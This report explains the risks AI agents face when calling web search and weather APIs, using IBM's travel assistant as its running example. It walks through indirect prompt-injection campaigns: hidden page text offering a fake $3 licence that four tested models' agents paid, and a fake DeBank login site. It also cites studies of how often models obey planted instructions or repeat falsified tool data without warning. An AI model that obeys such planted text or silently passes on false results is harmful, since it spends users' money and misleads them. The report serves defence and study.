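# Security and cost risks when AI agents call web search and weather services

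## What happens when an agent calls a search engine or a weather service?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until the task is done. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write a plausible continuation of any text it is given. On its own, the model has no access to this week's news or tomorrow's weather forecast, so developers connect it to outside services such as search engines and weather services. The agent's owner does not control those services. Their answers may be false or malicious, the requests may contain information that the user wanted to keep private, and each request may use up part of an allowance or add to a bill. All of these risks arise from one short exchange between the agent and the service.

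IBM's *AI agent security best practices guide* describes a travel assistant simple enough to show the whole exchange. Its two tools are web search through DuckDuckGo and forecasts from Open-Meteo, a weather service that is free for non-commercial use. IBM builds the assistant in stages, and at one stage gives it both tools with no restrictions, oversight or log, as an example of what to avoid. IBM asks only a later, guarded version a question, "What to do in Philadelphia?", but a user could ask the unrestricted version the same thing.

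### The parts

The language model can only write text, so the runtime contacts DuckDuckGo for it. The runtime is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. In IBM's example, the runtime is BeeAI, a framework for building agents, and the model is a small one from IBM's Granite family that runs on the developer's own computer.

A tool call is a request that the model writes, such as a search query or a place and date, for the runtime to send to a service. LangChain's *Tools and Toolkits* defines a tool as something that takes inputs generated by a model and passes its outputs back to a model. Zitnik Lab's *Open Meteo Tools* gives a sample call for past weather that consists of the tool's name, a latitude, a longitude, a start date and an end date. The runtime turns the call into a request to the service's API, an interface through which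 one program requests data or actions from another. The runtime then places the service's response, called the tool return, in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, history and earlier tool returns.

Many services identify the paying or registered user by an API key, which is a secret string. They also limit the number of requests they accept in a short period (a rate limit) and often the total they allow an account (a quota). The travel assistant needs no key for either tool. Other search tools do, such as the one in Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, which looks for a key to the Brave search service in the computer's settings and by default sends at most one query per second. Another of IBM's BeeAI examples is a research agent that uses the search service Tavily. Its key is kept in the program's settings and the model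 supplies only the query, which is sensible because the model cannot repeat a key that never enters its context.

Developers once had to write a separate connection for each service. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so any agent that supports it can use any service that offers it. Google provides weather data through MCP, and its *MCP Tools Reference* lists the inputs as a location and, for a forecast, a date and sometimes an hour. The travel assistant uses BeeAI's ready-made tools instead, but either way the agent calls the tool and the tool returns a result.

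### One question, step by step

IBM's guide doesn't show output from a run. The order of events comes from *Requirement Agent*, the BeeAI documentation page on this type of agent.

The runtime starts with an empty history that has no length limit. It sends the model the agent's instructions, the user's question and a description of each available tool. The context is short at this point, with two tool descriptions and a five-word question.

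The model now chooses which tools to call, if any. In the open version it can skip both, and a small model may well do so and answer from what it learned in training. If it checks the weather, it writes a call to the weather tool with the place name and a start and end date. The user gave no dates and a language model has no clock, so the dates are a guess unless the runtime has put today's date in the context.

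Open-Meteo's forecast service accepts coordinates, not place names, so the software first has to look up the coordinates. Open-Meteo's *Geocoding API* takes a name such as "Philadelphia" and returns up to ten matching places by default, each with its latitude, longitude, country and, where known, population. The software has to choose one, since there is a Philadelphia in Mississippi as well as in Pennsylvania. Google's weather tool tries to avoid this ambiguity by telling the model always to add a region or country. The software then sends another request to the forecast service with the chosen coordinates and a list of weather variables.

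So far the machine has sent out two requests, and neither contains the user's question, partly because the model runs locally. If the developer had used a model on a company's servers, the agent would send that company the entire context at every step, even before calling a tool.

The forecast comes back as JSON, a text format made of labels and values. According to Open-Meteo's *Weather Forecast API*, the reply contains the coordinates, the time zone, a list of times, a list of numbers for each variable and the units. By default, the forecast covers seven days hour by hour, so each hourly variable has 168 numbers. Weather conditions are also given as numbers, such as 61 for slight rain and 95 for a thunderstorm. The runtime adds the reply to the history and calls the model again. The context now contains the question, the model's call and the forecast.

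Next the model writes a search query. It has much more freedom here because a query can be any string of words. If the forecast shows rain on Saturday, the model might search for indoor events in Philadelphia that weekend. The runtime sends the query to DuckDuckGo and adds the results to the history. On the third call, the model reads the history so far and either searches again or finishes.

IBM's *BeeAI Requirement Agent* explains that this type of agent treats everything as a tool, including the final answer, so finishing is also a tool call. Anything that can influence the model's choice of search query can therefore also influence whether it stops. The framework checks for repeated patterns of calls and can end a run at a maximum number of iterations, so "no restrictions" is a slight exaggeration even for the open version.

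The forecast and the search results stay in the conversation history after the model has used them. The model has no other memory of the run, so at every step the runtime sends it the instructions and the whole conversation so far. The model therefore rereads an early result at each later step, and again for a follow-up question ("and on Sunday?") if the application keeps the same history.

### Free text and numbers

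The two services differ most in who wrote the content they return. CloudWeGo's *Tool*, which documents a DuckDuckGo search tool for a different agent framework, includes a sample return with a title, web address and summary for each result. One result is the framework's own GitHub page, with a summary that includes the claim that the project "aims to be the ultimate LLM application development framework". This advertising is harmless, but the page's owner wrote it and the search tool passed it to the model. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to do the same.

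With the tools IBM gives it, the travel assistant never opens a page and receives only what the search tool returns. A summary gives a page's author less room than a full page would, but it can still hold a sentence or two the author chose.

A forecast leaves little room for malicious text. Open-Meteo returns a few structured fields, and a program can check that a temperature is a number within a believable range before passing it to the model. No comparable check exists for a summary of a web page, because almost any sentence is a possible summary. Open-Meteo's replies can still contain text, including place names in geocoding results and a written reason when a request fails.

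Structured data can still be wrong, since a wrong forecast has the same form as a right one. Calling the weather service "one provider" is also a simplification, because Open-Meteo's *Free Weather API* describes a service that draws on more than 15 national weather services. Open-Meteo's list of sources marks the Australian model as not updated since June 2025 and the Korean one since March 2026. An agent that reads only the returned temperatures cannot detect such problems in the sources.

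### Where harm can enter

Harm can enter this exchange at four places: the outgoing request, the returned content, the retained history and the account that pays.

The model writes the outgoing request, which goes to a third party. A query for "indoor events in Philadelphia" gives nothing away, but if the user mentioned earlier that they are travelling for cancer treatment, the model may include this simply to get better results, with no attacker involved. Weather requests can also be revealing, since Google's tool accepts a full street address. It may also be unclear who receives a query. The tool in Zitnik Lab's *Web Search Tools* works with multiple search engines and offers six more search services to developers who opt in.

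The returned content exposes the model to text written by other people. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for whoever wrote the content instead of for its user. For instance, a hotel's owner could add a line to the hotel's page telling AI assistants to recommend it above all others. The attack is called "indirect" to distinguish it from one in which a malicious user types the instructions into the conversation. ADK, Google's kit for building agents, lists both as sources of risk.

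A model may follow an instruction that it finds in a search result. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate instructions from content. Conventional software is built to keep commands and data separate, but an agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved web page as text in one context. The runtime can label each piece, but no hard barrier enforces the labels, so whether the model follows them depends on its training.

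Planted instructions most likely come from a page's author, since publishing a page takes no special access. An attacker who has taken over a provider's systems could also send them, and could corrupt fields that look safe, such as the temperatures. The damage depends on the agent's other tools. The travel assistant can search, fetch forecasts and answer, so a planted instruction could skew its recommendations or trigger more searches. The same instruction would be far more dangerous in an agent that can also send email or make payments.

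The retained history makes both of these problems last longer. IBM warns that an agent's memory can quietly accumulate API keys, personal data and details of internal systems, and keep them for longer than the user intended. The model also draws on this history to write its next request, so a private detail from the start of a conversation can surface in a search much later. A planted sentence that has no effect when the model first reads it is likewise still there at the next step. In the next stage of its guide, IBM caps the memory at 20,480 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but a secret key or a one-line instruction takes up only a tiny part of that.

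It is easy to overlook who pays in IBM's example because a run costs almost nothing. The model runs on the developer's machine, and neither service requires a key. With a commercial search service and a hosted model, every step would cost money. A malicious user could then run up the bill with requests that need many lookups, and a web page's author could do the same by planting an instruction that keeps the agent searching. Free services can still cut off an agent that sends too many requests.

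Excess requests often involve no attacker. Open-Meteo's own example of a failed request contains a misspelled variable, "tempeture_2m", a mistake a model can also make when it writes a request. A model that reads the error and corrects the spelling makes only one extra request, but one that keeps resending the same request affects the account much as an attack would. Xu and colleagues classify threats by whether they come from flaws in the agent itself, outside adversaries, or the interaction between an agent and its surroundings, and they put failed tool calls in the last group.

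### Two older problems

Some of these problems are older than language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious API security risks, and two entries in the 2023 edition fit parts of the travel assistant's situation fairly well.

Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* lists unsafe consumption of APIs in tenth place, as a new entry in the 2023 edition. The entry covers programs that rely on other people's services. According to the security company Mend.io, in *The Latest Trends in API Security*, developers tend to trust data from a third-party API more than user input and check it less strictly, so attackers target the third party. The site APIsecurity.io gives two cases in *API10:2023 Unsafe Consumption of APIs*. The first concerns the outgoing request, where a provider stores data that a customer's program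 sent to it, in violation of rules that bind the customer. The second concerns the returned content, where an attacker breaks into a provider, which then passes malicious data on to its customers.

The standard advice is to distrust and filter all incoming data, whatever its origin. This works reasonably well for the site's example, SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands inside ordinary data, because the commands have a fixed grammar and the program can keep them apart from the data. The advice still applies to agents, but it is much harder to carry out because an instruction to a language model can be any sentence in any language.

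Unrestricted resource consumption is fourth on the list. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Resource Consumption?* describes it as an API's failure to limit how much processing, memory, storage or bandwidth a client can use, which leads to outages, slow service or large bills. The bills can include charges from other companies. The Japanese translation of the OWASP entry, *API4:2023 制限のないリソース消費 (Unrestricted Resource Consumption)*, mentions text messages, phone calls and identity checks that the API's owner buys from them and pays for by the request. It adds that attackers cannot see the costs they cause, but can estimate them from the provider's pricing.

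OWASP wrote this entry for people who run an API, but it also applies to the travel assistant's owner once the assistant, itself a customer of two APIs, is on a public website. The short run described above, with one forecast and one search, takes three calls to the model and three requests to outside services. If the model and the services charge for use, a visitor's five-word question results in six charges, and without a limit on questions the same visitor can keep asking all day.

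## Can a web page give orders to the agent that reads it?

A web page can sometimes give orders to an agent, because the model reads the page's text alongside the user's request and may act on it as if the user had written it. The page has no technical control over the agent. The risk depends on how many hostile pages exist, how often an agent meets one, and how often the model then does what the page's author wants. Most published figures measure only one of these, and a high or low figure for one is little evidence about the others.

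### Why a model may follow text on a page

No hard barrier separates the user's request from the retrieved text. Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds online would not solve this, because people often send agents to the web to find instructions. A programmer's agent that looks up how to install software should carry out the installation steps it finds. If the travel assistant reads on a museum's page that visitors should book ahead, it should tell the user. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker who can guess the request can write an instruction that appears to serve it.

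A cruder attacker orders the model to drop its task and do something else. This requires no knowledge of what the user asked for, so the attacker can put the same sentence on any page and aim it at any agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 planted instructions from the web. They found an order of this kind in 99% of them, and 43% also contained wording meant to switch off the model's safety rules. They searched for phrases typical of such orders, so their method favoured finding them.

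Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. This could happen, for instance, with an agent that checks travel news every morning on a schedule.

### From a planted page to the agent's next action

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two real campaigns and traces every step of the first, from the attacker's website to the agent's action. Zscaler sells security software and benefits from attention to such threats, but it documents the sites in some detail.

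The attacker first published a website that looks like documentation for a fake Python library. A library is ready-made code that programmers add to their own. The page's style settings push one passage far off the screen, where a person cannot see it. This passage presents a $3 developer licence as the way to clear an error message. The attacker put the same offer in the page's structured data, which are labelled fields that websites provide for search engines. Agents may give these fields more weight than ordinary text, though Zscaler cautions that this varies from one agent to another. The attacker also targeted human programmers by offering the same licence on the visible page, with payment by card or cryptocurrency.

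The page then had to appear in search results. The attacker filled the page's code with keywords that match searches about installing the library or fixing its errors, a practice known as search engine poisoning. Zscaler shows the site at the top of the results, which was probably easy to achieve because few legitimate pages discuss a library that doesn't exist. Giving an agent a reason to search for the library is harder. The attacker had ten repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that link to this website and others like it, so an agent that came across one of them might then look up the library.

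The search tool determines what the model receives next. The travel assistant gets only titles, addresses and short summaries, but according to Firecrawl's *What Is a Web Search API?*, a guide from a company that sells such a service, modern search APIs for agents also return the full content of pages. This saves the agent a step, but it gives an attacker much more room to plant instructions. It can also make a hidden passage look like any other paragraph. A browser uses the page's style settings to keep the passage off the screen, while a program that only extracts the text ignores those settings.

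Other tools add a step between the web page and the agent. In Anthropic's Claude agent, one tool returns search results with descriptions, and a second loads a chosen page, which a language model condenses before the agent reads it. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), explains that planted text can still get through if it is disguised as reference material. The condensing model has the same weakness as the agent because it also reads text written by a stranger.

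By this point the model's context contains an error, an explanation and a remedy that costs $3. If the model accepts the remedy and has a payment tool, it writes a call to that tool. The runtime executes the call because it is valid and the tool is approved. After a cryptocurrency payment, the website generates and displays a fake API key, so the agent could well report that it had solved the problem.

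Zscaler does not show that any agent outside its own tests has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the address in earlier frauds.

The second campaign involves no payment and works if the agent just gives its user a wrong answer. Its website imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and uses a similar address. Hidden text near the bottom contains instructions for models to treat the site as the official one and to rank it first for searches about logging in or downloading the app. The site's structured data falsely names DeBank's real website as the publisher.

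Attackers have tried other ways to reach an agent's money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes cases found by the security company Forcepoint. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step directions for agents that can pay. Another was designed to route payments to a donation link. A third appeared to be a test, perhaps to learn which AI systems respond before a more serious attack. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. However, neither Forcepoint nor Google, which published its own study that week, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

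### How many such pages exist?

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts of prompt injections on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contains 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a detection model over so many pages would have cost too much, so they looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

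They were left with 12,075 instructions aimed at machines, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They then added about 3,300 cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers. Most of their percentages describe the combined set of 15,387.

About 70% of these instructions are in parts of a page that people never see. Just over half of all the instructions are in response headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Others are in structured data or code comments. Many of the rest are in the page's main text but hidden, for instance in letters that are almost the same colour as the background. Altogether, 87% are invisible, and the researchers could confirm that a person would see the instruction in only 236 cases.

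An agent can visit one of these pages without its model receiving the instruction hidden there. About half of the instructions in this collection are in the response headers, which a search tool drops if it passes on only the text of the page.

In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% of the instructions came from the people who run the sites. Another 17.6% came from other parties who post on a platform, for example in job advertisements, and 1.8% (220 cases) came from ordinary users in places such as forum comments. An attacker can therefore reach an agent through a respectable website that publishes comments or reviews, but this was rare in the data.

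The purposes are also less sinister than the word "attack" suggests. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim and allowed one instruction to have several. The largest group, 8,894 cases, is meant to disrupt the reader, usually by making it produce random or endless text. In 4,093 cases the aim is to protect personal information or copyrighted material from reuse, and in 3,096 it is to expose automated visitors, for example by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. In 1,521 cases the aim is to improve someone's reputation, like the hotel owner who wants a recommendation. Only 13 instructions are meant to obtain secrets or the model's own instructions.

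In this collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the texts, so the common ones should be fairly easy to filter. Injections also often stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one.

The true number of pages is certainly higher, because Khodayari and colleagues searched only for known phrases in text. They would have missed unfamiliar or disguised wording, most other languages, images, and pages that show an instruction only to AI agents. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat researchers, describes some disguised injections that they observed. The search could also have missed the fake library, since a page that simply offers a paid licence to fix an error may contain none of the 3,963 phrases.

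Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a scan of the same archive. Google also started by searching for typical phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and had people review the results. It found pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI away. One site sends AI visitors to a page that never stops loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete a visitor's files, but these were mostly unsophisticated and seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

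The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

### How often does an agent meet one?

An agent reads the pages that a search service ranks highly for its query, not random pages from an archive, and this ranking can either reduce or increase the danger. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains, which should help an agent that stays on well-known sites. But both campaigns that Zscaler found used pages written to rank well for particular searches.

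AIR Security, a start-up, has tested search results directly in two studies. The company makes a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), so alarming results help its sales.

Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, describes the larger study, the WebSec Benchmark of November 23, 2026. AIR took 8,684 recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed real software problems, selected the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 searches, but AIR used 4,719, and Faisal does not explain how it arrived at that number. The searches were ordinary questions about errors, installation and choosing libraries, and none mentioned anything malicious.

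AIR sent the queries to eight search APIs: Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com. It checked more than 282,000 results and fetched each page twice, once as an AI agent and once as a browser, to catch sites that show agents something different. Every service returned known-malicious content, from 0.8% of searches for the best service to 2.2% for the worst.

In total, 534 searches returned content already known to be malicious. If AIR sent every query to all eight services, it made 37,752 searches, and about 1.4% of them returned such content. Faisal also reports 1,026 exposures to "malicious or risky" content, but that count includes material that AIR considered dangerous without any earlier record of harm.

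A rate of 1% or 2% per search adds up when an agent searches many times. If the searches were independent, an agent that ran 20 searches per task would encounter known-malicious content in about 15% of tasks at the lowest rate and 36% at the highest. The real figures are probably lower, because related searches tend to return the same pages.

The benchmark measures more than prompt injection. AIR describes six patterns of attack, including injection, documentation pages for packages whose names imitate real ones, and abandoned websites under new ownership. In one case, a page built to rank first for searches about cryptocurrency projects led to a program that AIR linked to known malware campaigns. Such a page can harm an agent's user by offering a dangerous download, even if it contains no instructions to the model. Faisal gives no separate rate for injection, and nobody outside AIR can calculate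 one yet because the company has not published its queries or scanner.

A travel assistant asked about indoor events in Philadelphia may also not face the same 0.8% to 2.2% risk. Programmers are attractive targets because their agents often install software, and AIR deliberately chose the sessions with the most searching.

AIR's earlier study, "Web Hole", is about websites whose owners have let their addresses expire. A search service can keep listing such a site after it has gone, and anyone who registers the address takes over its place in the results without breaking into anything. Antipov reports that AIR tried about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants, examined about 6,500 sites and found 36 addresses that were still in the results but available to register. One came up for a question about a Python error.

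This is roughly one site in 180. All 36 were dead when checked, so they measure an opportunity for attackers, not the number of attacks. By November AIR listed re-registered sites among the patterns in its benchmark, but Faisal does not say how many it found. AIR has not shown mass exploitation through abandoned addresses, even in the benchmark, where it recorded what the search services returned and not what any agent did next.

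### How often does the model obey?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had collected, each worded differently, on 13 models. They gave every model the page in four formats and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Failed with an error |
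|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format because converting a page to it removes clues in the code that a passage is hidden or is only a comment. The full server response was too long for some models to process, and a model that fails before it writes a summary cannot follow a planted instruction. The results therefore don't show that agents should always read the full response.

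The often-quoted figure of "up to 8%" is the rate at which small models followed instructions in plain text. That group had three models, so the figure represents about 24 of 300 runs. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text. Across all formats, models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%.

Plain text also omits the response headers, so the model never receives any injection placed there. If some of the 100 injections came from headers, the 3.9% understates how often models follow the injections they do receive. The researchers counted each distinct wording once, however many pages used it, so the results describe the variety of injections on the web and not the average affected page.

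Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from obeying it. The closed models, whose makers do not release them for download, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and still followed it, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested text with a warning about the page.

A summary is also an easy test in one respect, because the model only has to write. Zscaler gave its test agent browsing and payment tools, with no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. It exposed the agent to the fake library's website with 26 different models in turn. The agent made the payment with four of them: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two are Google models, so the problem is not confined to small or freely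 available models, though newer models may behave differently.

In its test of the fake DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which addresses they would trust. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the context also included the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context included other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the context included no other source. An agent searching for a little-known hotel may not find a genuine site to compare with a fake one.

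Four models out of 26 is about 15%, but this is not comparable to the 1.6% from the summaries because Zscaler counted models, while Khodayari and colleagues counted runs. Zscaler also tested one carefully written page that seemed to help with the task, whereas the collected injections were mostly crude orders to abandon it. Tests with attacks designed to succeed can give far higher rates, up to 90.5% for one older model in *SafeSearch* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web.

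Multiplying the share of searches that return something malicious (1.4%) by the rate at which models obey instructions in a page (1.6%) doesn't show how often a planted page would succeed against a real agent. The result would be about one search in 4,500, but the first figure includes malware and fake software packages, and the second comes from models that summarised a page they had been given, often one whose author only wanted to confuse or detect machines. A useful estimate would need a test of one agent, with its actual search service, on a representative set of tasks.

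### Why the harm depends on the agent's other tools

A model that obeys a web page's instructions can do only what its tools allow. Forcepoint's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, call an assistant that can only summarise "low-risk" and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a "high-impact target". Antipov makes a similar distinction for abandoned websites, saying that an agent that only retells what it finds may give a distorted answer, while one with command-line access could run an attacker's code.

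The harm an injection can do also depends on what the agent can read. Khodayari and colleagues note that customer-support agents may have access to user data, a company's internal systems or its transactions, so even a rare injection could have serious consequences. If such an agent can also send external requests, an injection could be used to steal data.

An agent that can only answer is perhaps riskier than the label "low-risk" suggests, because its user can act on the answer. Someone who asks for the DeBank login page and receives the address of the imitation may enter their details there. The answer can also mislead other software. Zscaler warns that a false verdict about a website can be saved among the documents an agent consults later, and a future run could then repeat it without visiting the site.

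If a sentence planted on a hotel's page gets the travel assistant to recommend that hotel, the user can still compare it with others before booking. If the developer then adds a tool that books and pays for rooms, the same sentence can get the assistant to spend the user's money before the user has seen the recommendation. The page, the search service and the model's chance of being fooled may all be the same as before.

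## What happens when the returned information is false?

An agent that receives false information usually passes it on to the user or acts on it, seldom with a warning. A filter can look for the wording of a planted instruction, but a false temperature contains no such wording. If a weather service returns 24°C when the correct forecast is 31°C, the agent carries out the task it was given with the wrong number. An outdated source or a software bug can produce the same reply without any attacker.

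### A false forecast in the travel assistant

Suppose a user asks IBM's travel assistant what to do in Philadelphia on Saturday. The correct forecast for the afternoon is a thunderstorm (code 95), but the weather service returns the code for slight rain (61). Someone may have broken into the service, or one of the national forecasts it uses may be out of date.

The runtime can check the reply before the model reads it, but this reply passes because it is valid JSON, every hour has a value, and 61 is a real weather code. The model reads "slight rain" and searches for outdoor events that go ahead in wet weather. It picks a walking tour from the genuine search results and tells the user to take an umbrella.

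One wrong number in the forecast has affected the search query, the choice of event and the advice. The search results are unlikely to reveal the error, because the model searched for events and not for weather. The user may see the recommendation without the forecast behind it.

A program can check that each value is believable and that the values are consistent with each other. For example, it can reject a reply that pairs a code for slight rain with a figure for torrential rain, though a careful attacker would change both. It can also detect a reply about the wrong place by comparing the coordinates in the reply with the ones it requested. This check doesn't help if the software requested the wrong place. If it chose Philadelphia, Mississippi, but the user is visiting a different Philadelphia, the coordinates will match and the forecast will be correct for the wrong city.

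### The 2024 experiment on weather data

In *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5-turbo and an early Gemini model, both now long out of date, handled altered weather data. They used weather questions from WikiQA, a public question set, and changed the replies from a service called WeatherAPI before the models turned them into answers.

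The attacks altered the location, the temperature or both. Deletion removed the value. Insertion added misleading content, such as the word "not" before the place name. Substitution replaced the value with a false one, such as "Sydney" for the real location. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of valid cases in which the change carried through to the answer.

| Model and altered field | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
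|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, location | 93.1% | 57.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, temperature | 86.7% | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, both | 88.4% | 64.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini, location | 91.3% | 73.5% | 90.1% |
| Gemini, temperature | 100.0% | 73.3% | 92.3% |
| Gemini, both | 90.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% |

The substitution figure combines two rates, one for removing the true value from the answer and one for getting the false value into it. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower of the two. (For Gemini and temperature, the two published rates give 90.8% and not 92.3%, which changes little.)

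Zhao and colleagues write that the models were generally more vulnerable to substitution than to deletion, but deletion has the higher rate in four of the six rows. Substitution is still the bigger problem for a defender, because a simple program can detect a missing temperature or the word "not" added before a place name, but it can't tell a false temperature from a true one.

Insertion worked less well with the other two services in the study. The researchers altered dates in replies from MediaWiki, the interface to Wikipedia, and insertion succeeded in 30.1% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo and 33.7% with Gemini. They altered the names of people, organisations and places in replies from NewsAPI, and the rates were 11.8% and 8.2% respectively. Substitution succeeded in 64% to 84% of cases across these two services.

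The researchers suggest that a model resists a change that contradicts its existing knowledge. When they altered a passage to say that midlife crises typically occur between the ages of 1 and 60, the model still answered 40 to 60. They also think that models with better reasoning are more likely to detect inconsistencies, and that their own software for finding names and dates limited some attacks. The models may also have withstood some attacks simply because insertion leaves the true value in the reply. If someone adds a second name after a company's name, the model can still use the first.

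If the explanation about prior knowledge is right, a model will probably have trouble spotting a false forecast, because its training can teach it when midlife crises happen but not next Saturday's temperature.

The paper doesn't give the number of weather questions. Rates such as 93.10% and 89.65% would fit 27 and 26 out of 29, so the sample may have been small. If so, differences of a few points between rows probably mean little. No one appears to have published a repeat with weather data on current models.

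### Newer models and altered numbers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that runs code, then falsified the tool's output by multiplying or dividing every number by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. The models gave a falsified number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. When the sign was still right, the models did so about half the time, even on problems they could solve without the tool.

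On average, these models solved 85% of the problems unaided, so they usually had their own answer to compare with the tool's. They would have no such answer for a weather forecast, so the rate could well be higher.

The same researchers also rewrote search results for 418 factual questions. When the results supported a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it in 68.0% of the cases where they received it. When the results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the rate was still 12.6%. The models were more easily misled about facts that change quickly.

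Four stronger models did better but were still unreliable. On 90 of these questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. The test was hard because the researchers falsified every result that contained the right answer, so an agent that searched again received more false results. The test therefore resembles using a search service that is wrong throughout, rather than finding a single bad page.

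Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content from the search or code tools contained a warning, and most of those came from a single model. Without that model, the figure was 1.5%. Some models had detected the problem. In the arithmetic test, two Qwen models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they gave the false number. In most of these runs, they had also written down the correct number.

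A tool that repeatedly returns misleading results can be worse for an agent than no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. It scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 52.7 when the tool returned no evidence, and 2.8 when the tool kept returning passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o is an old model, but the three conditions ranked in the same order for every other model they tested.

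### One false page among true ones

A web search normally returns several pages, so an agent could use the true ones to reject a false one. The benchmark *SafeSearch* tests whether agents do this. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, planted instructions and misinformation. In each case the agent receives an ordinary question and genuine search results, plus one unreliable page that a language model wrote for the test.

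The researchers tried three agent designs. The simplest runs one search, using the user's exact words, and gives the results to the model. The second lets the model write up to three searches of its own. The third is a "deep research" agent, which splits up the question, searches in several rounds and reviews what it has found. The highest attack success rate, the 90.5% in the previous section, was for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design. The same model's rate fell to 77.8% when it could write its own searches and to 57.4% with deep research.

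The choice of model made an even larger difference. GPT-5 had a rate of 5.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4.6% when they could write their own searches. But in all three designs, misinformation succeeded more often on average than planted instructions.

| Agent design | Planted instructions | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed search (17 models) | 55.3% | 72.9% |
| Up to three searches (17 models) | 45.5% | 61.4% |
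| Deep research (5 models) | 10.5% | 57.1% |

The researchers kept only test cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so these rates do not predict how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

They also examined unaltered search results. Of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. They then asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, and search reversed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. In one case they cite, a developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500.

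In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) isolated the effect of a single false article. They generated four small artificial webs with thousands of articles in total, so they knew which claims were true and could remove questions that a model could answer from memory. They then asked 587 questions, ten times each, with and without a plausible false article at the top of the first search results.

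When the search results included a false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were still available and the models could search without limit, but GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the task was possible. However, the models were given only a plain prompt, with no advice about checking sources.

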